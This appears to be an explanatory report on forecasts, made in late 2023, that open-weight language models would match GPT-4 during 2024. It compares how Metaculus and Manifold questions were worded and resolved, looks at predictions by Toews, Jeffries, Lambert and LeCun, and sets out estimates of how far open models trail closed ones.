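Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates into a community forecast. On 28 September 2023, eleven weeks before the interview, it opened *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), a question that nearly matches the broad reading. In the end, 108 people estimated the probability that a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be "widely available for download" before 1 January 2025. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

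The Metaculus community's final probability was 99%, but forecasters could keep updating until the answer was known, so that figure doesn't show how hard the forecast was in December 2023. The community's score is a better guide because it is averaged over time. At each moment, a forecast scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The score is 0 if p is 50% and 100 if p is 100%.

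Metaculus gave the community's forecast a score of 35.3. A steady forecast of about 64% would have earned that score, or one of about 73% if the five months left when the question ended early count as zero. The actual forecast varied and probably rose as better open models came out in the spring, so it may well have been lower in mid-December. A reasonable guess is that the community thought the broad claim somewhat more likely than not.

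The odds that Mistral in particular would do it must have been lower, probably much lower, because it had only 22 people and was competing with Meta.

### The same models under different rules

On Manifold, a similar site, users bet play money, and the person who writes a question usually also decides its answer. Users wrote several questions about open models and GPT-4, but the questions' definitions differed enough that the same releases could lead to different answers.

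One of them, Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, set the threshold at the original GPT-4's 86.4%. Its creator cared about misuse, and so counted any weights that people outside the company could obtain, including research-only releases and stolen files. By that rule both Mistral Large 2 and the leaked Miqu were open. But the rules didn't specify whether to test base models or assistants, and only the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B reaches the threshold. A commenter also pointed out that researchers had already "beaten" GPT-4 with a 13-billion-parameter model by contaminating its training data, so on a literal reading the answer was already yes.

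Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* required an open model to come within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. One trader asked which version of GPT-4 was meant. Another argued that if it was the original, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B should settle the question. That would put the date in June 2024, a month before Llama 3.1 405B, even though Nemotron's base version fell five points short of GPT-4 on MMLU.

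Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required Meta's model to have a higher average than GPT-4 on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. Meta had not reported a HellaSwag score for Llama 3.1 405B, so nobody could calculate the average. The creator resolved the question as Yes anyway in January 2025, citing the other two scores and the model's Arena rating. This was a sensible decision, although traders had bet on the three-test average.

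The strictest version was Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the standard and required an open model to beat it on "at least X" major benchmarks. The creator promised to specify X later but never did. The model's "codebase" also had to be public, and after Llama 3.1 405B came out, traders argued about whether that meant the training code, the code for running the model or the training data. The question ended in May 2025 without an answer. Llama 3.1 405B would probably have passed if judged only on Meta's tests.

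The wording also affected the probabilities traders gave. Apparently around the middle of 2024, Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* listed the AlpacaEval question at 83% and the GPT-4 Turbo question at 76%. Those figures are too late to show what traders thought in December 2023.

### Others who expected open models to catch up

Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer who had worked at the open-source software company Red Hat, made the prediction closest to Mensch's. He predicted in *Nine Big Predictions for AI in 2024* that an open-weight model would equal or surpass GPT-4 "on most major benchmarks". He became fully convinced only when Mistral released Mixtral. He also thought the leaders were slowing down. In his view, Google had failed to beat GPT-4 decisively with Gemini despite having every reason to, so he expected even GPT-5 to be only a little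 better unless someone found new techniques.

Jeffries warned readers to be skeptical of the exact year. He was most confident that hackers would steal and leak a model such as GPT-4 or Claude, calling this the "biggest lock" of his nine predictions, but no such leak came to light in 2024. His correct prediction about open models is therefore weak evidence that he could foresee what would happen that year.

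The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge also included open-source AI catching up with GPT-4 among its seven predictions for 2024. In early January, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in turning base models into assistants, wrote in *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s* (Lambert, 2024) as if an open model with GPT-4's published scores was close, and said that getting there by March or April would be "a huge achievement". He expected the real obstacle to be turning such a model into an assistant, because open developers' methods for this were far behind those of the closed labs. The result with Llama 3.1 405B was nearly the opposite, as it made a stronger showing as an assistant than as a base model.

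Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further than Mensch in October 2023, declaring that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". According to Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, traders at one point put the chance of that being clearly true by the end of 2025 at 12%. Mensch's forecast only required open models to reach the level OpenAI had already set with GPT-4. This was a fairly ordinary view among people who favored open models, but it was more unusual for a chief executive to promise that his own company would build such a model and give it away.

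### Why Toews could be right as well

Toews, whose Forbes column is the source for Mistral's "boast", made what looks like the opposite forecast in the same passage. In the fourth of his ten predictions for 2024, he argued that the best closed models would stay meaningfully ahead of the best open ones, that year and afterwards.

He wrote as if Mistral would deliver its model, but expected GPT-4 to be more than a year old by then and thought OpenAI might already have replaced it. He argued that following is easier than leading because the follower knows that the thing can be done.

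Toews also doubted that Meta would spend anywhere near as much as OpenAI on a model it meant to give away. Llama 2 had reportedly cost Meta about $20 million, while some observers expected GPT-5 to cost OpenAI around $2 billion. Mistral had far less money, and he suspected that it would end up keeping its most advanced models proprietary so that it could charge for them. It did so with Mistral Large by the end of February. He was too pessimistic about Meta, at least at GPT-4's level, since Llama 3.1 405B probably took more computation to train than GPT-4.

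The two forecasts are compatible because Mensch compared open models with GPT-4, a fixed target, while Toews compared them with the best closed models, which kept improving. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a little over 21 months before the end of 2024. Both forecasts would therefore be correct if the best open model always trailed the best closed model by a constant lag of up to 21 months, such as a year.

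Toews (2024) marked his prediction as right in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, published in December. He cited o1, a model that OpenAI had previewed in September, though he admitted that Meta's Llama 3 models and the delays to GPT-5 had made it tempting to think the gap was closing. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it replies, so it does better when it can use more computation on a question. OpenAI reported very large gains on some problems, with o1 solving 74% of those on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

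The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth described the year similarly in their annual State of AI Report. According to *A Year of Contending Forces*, a summary of the report, Claude, Gemini and Llama had largely caught up with GPT-4o before o1 set a higher standard.

Toews's grade depends heavily on o1. Epoch AI scores Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on its capability index and Llama 3.1 405B at 128, and in early August 2024 Claude was the only model above Llama. Someone grading the prediction that month could easily have marked it as wrong.

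Toews also conceded that open-weight alternatives had appeared within months of o1, and that some, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, seemed to rival it. He argued that the most important innovations still came from closed labs. That may be true, but he had predicted a meaningful margin in performance, and a lab can innovate first without keeping such a margin. His unqualified grade of "right" is defensible, though the result was closer than it suggests.

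Toews was not a neutral judge either, because he was grading his own predictions and is a partner at Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies. A Manifold question on the prediction was not an independent check, because its creator had promised to accept whatever Toews decided. In his favor, he judged four of his ten predictions to be wrong.

### A frontier model that was not in first place

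A second Metaculus question, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), seems to contradict Toews. It covered several years, and Metaculus resolved it as No for 1 January 2024 and Yes for 1 January 2025, then later annulled the part about 2026.

How much this counts against Toews depends on the meaning of "frontier". If a frontier model had to be the best in the world, o1 would have been a strong reason to answer No. The Yes makes more sense if the frontier can include models that trail the leader, such as others in the top group. An open model could then be at the frontier on 1 January 2025 while the best closed model was still meaningfully ahead.

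The Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* resolved yes for 2025, although its forecast in December 2024 was only 15%. A linked Metaculus question with 18 forecasters showed 20%. DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last week of December, which may have changed the answer. The forecasters may also have understood "frontier" more strictly than the people who resolved the question.

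Forecasters on the Metaculus question *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly...* gave OpenAI an 81% chance and Anthropic 15.4%. They gave Meta, the strongest open developer for most of the year, 0.1%. Only ten people took part.

### How far behind open models are

One way to measure the gap between open and closed models is by how long ago the best closed model first reached the best open model's current score on a test. Mixtral, released in December 2023, was about level with GPT-3.5, which was then about a year old. If open models had stayed a year behind, one would have matched GPT-4 in spring 2024, so the forecast left room for considerable delay. Some delay was likely, because GPT-4 was much harder to match than GPT-3.5. On fixed tests, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

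Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that open models were about a year behind closed ones, and in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that the gap repeatedly widens when a closed lab jumps ahead with a new method, then closes as other labs work out how it did so and open models catch up. By its measure, each catch-up has taken half as long as the one before. DeepSeek's release of R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025 fits this pattern, coming four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

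Most estimates of the lag in 2026 are between four and eight months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the average since January 2026 at roughly four months, or about eight points on Epoch's index. It also cites CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

The choice of test can change both the size of the gap and its trend. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that it reached zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding but grown moderately on most of the other tests.
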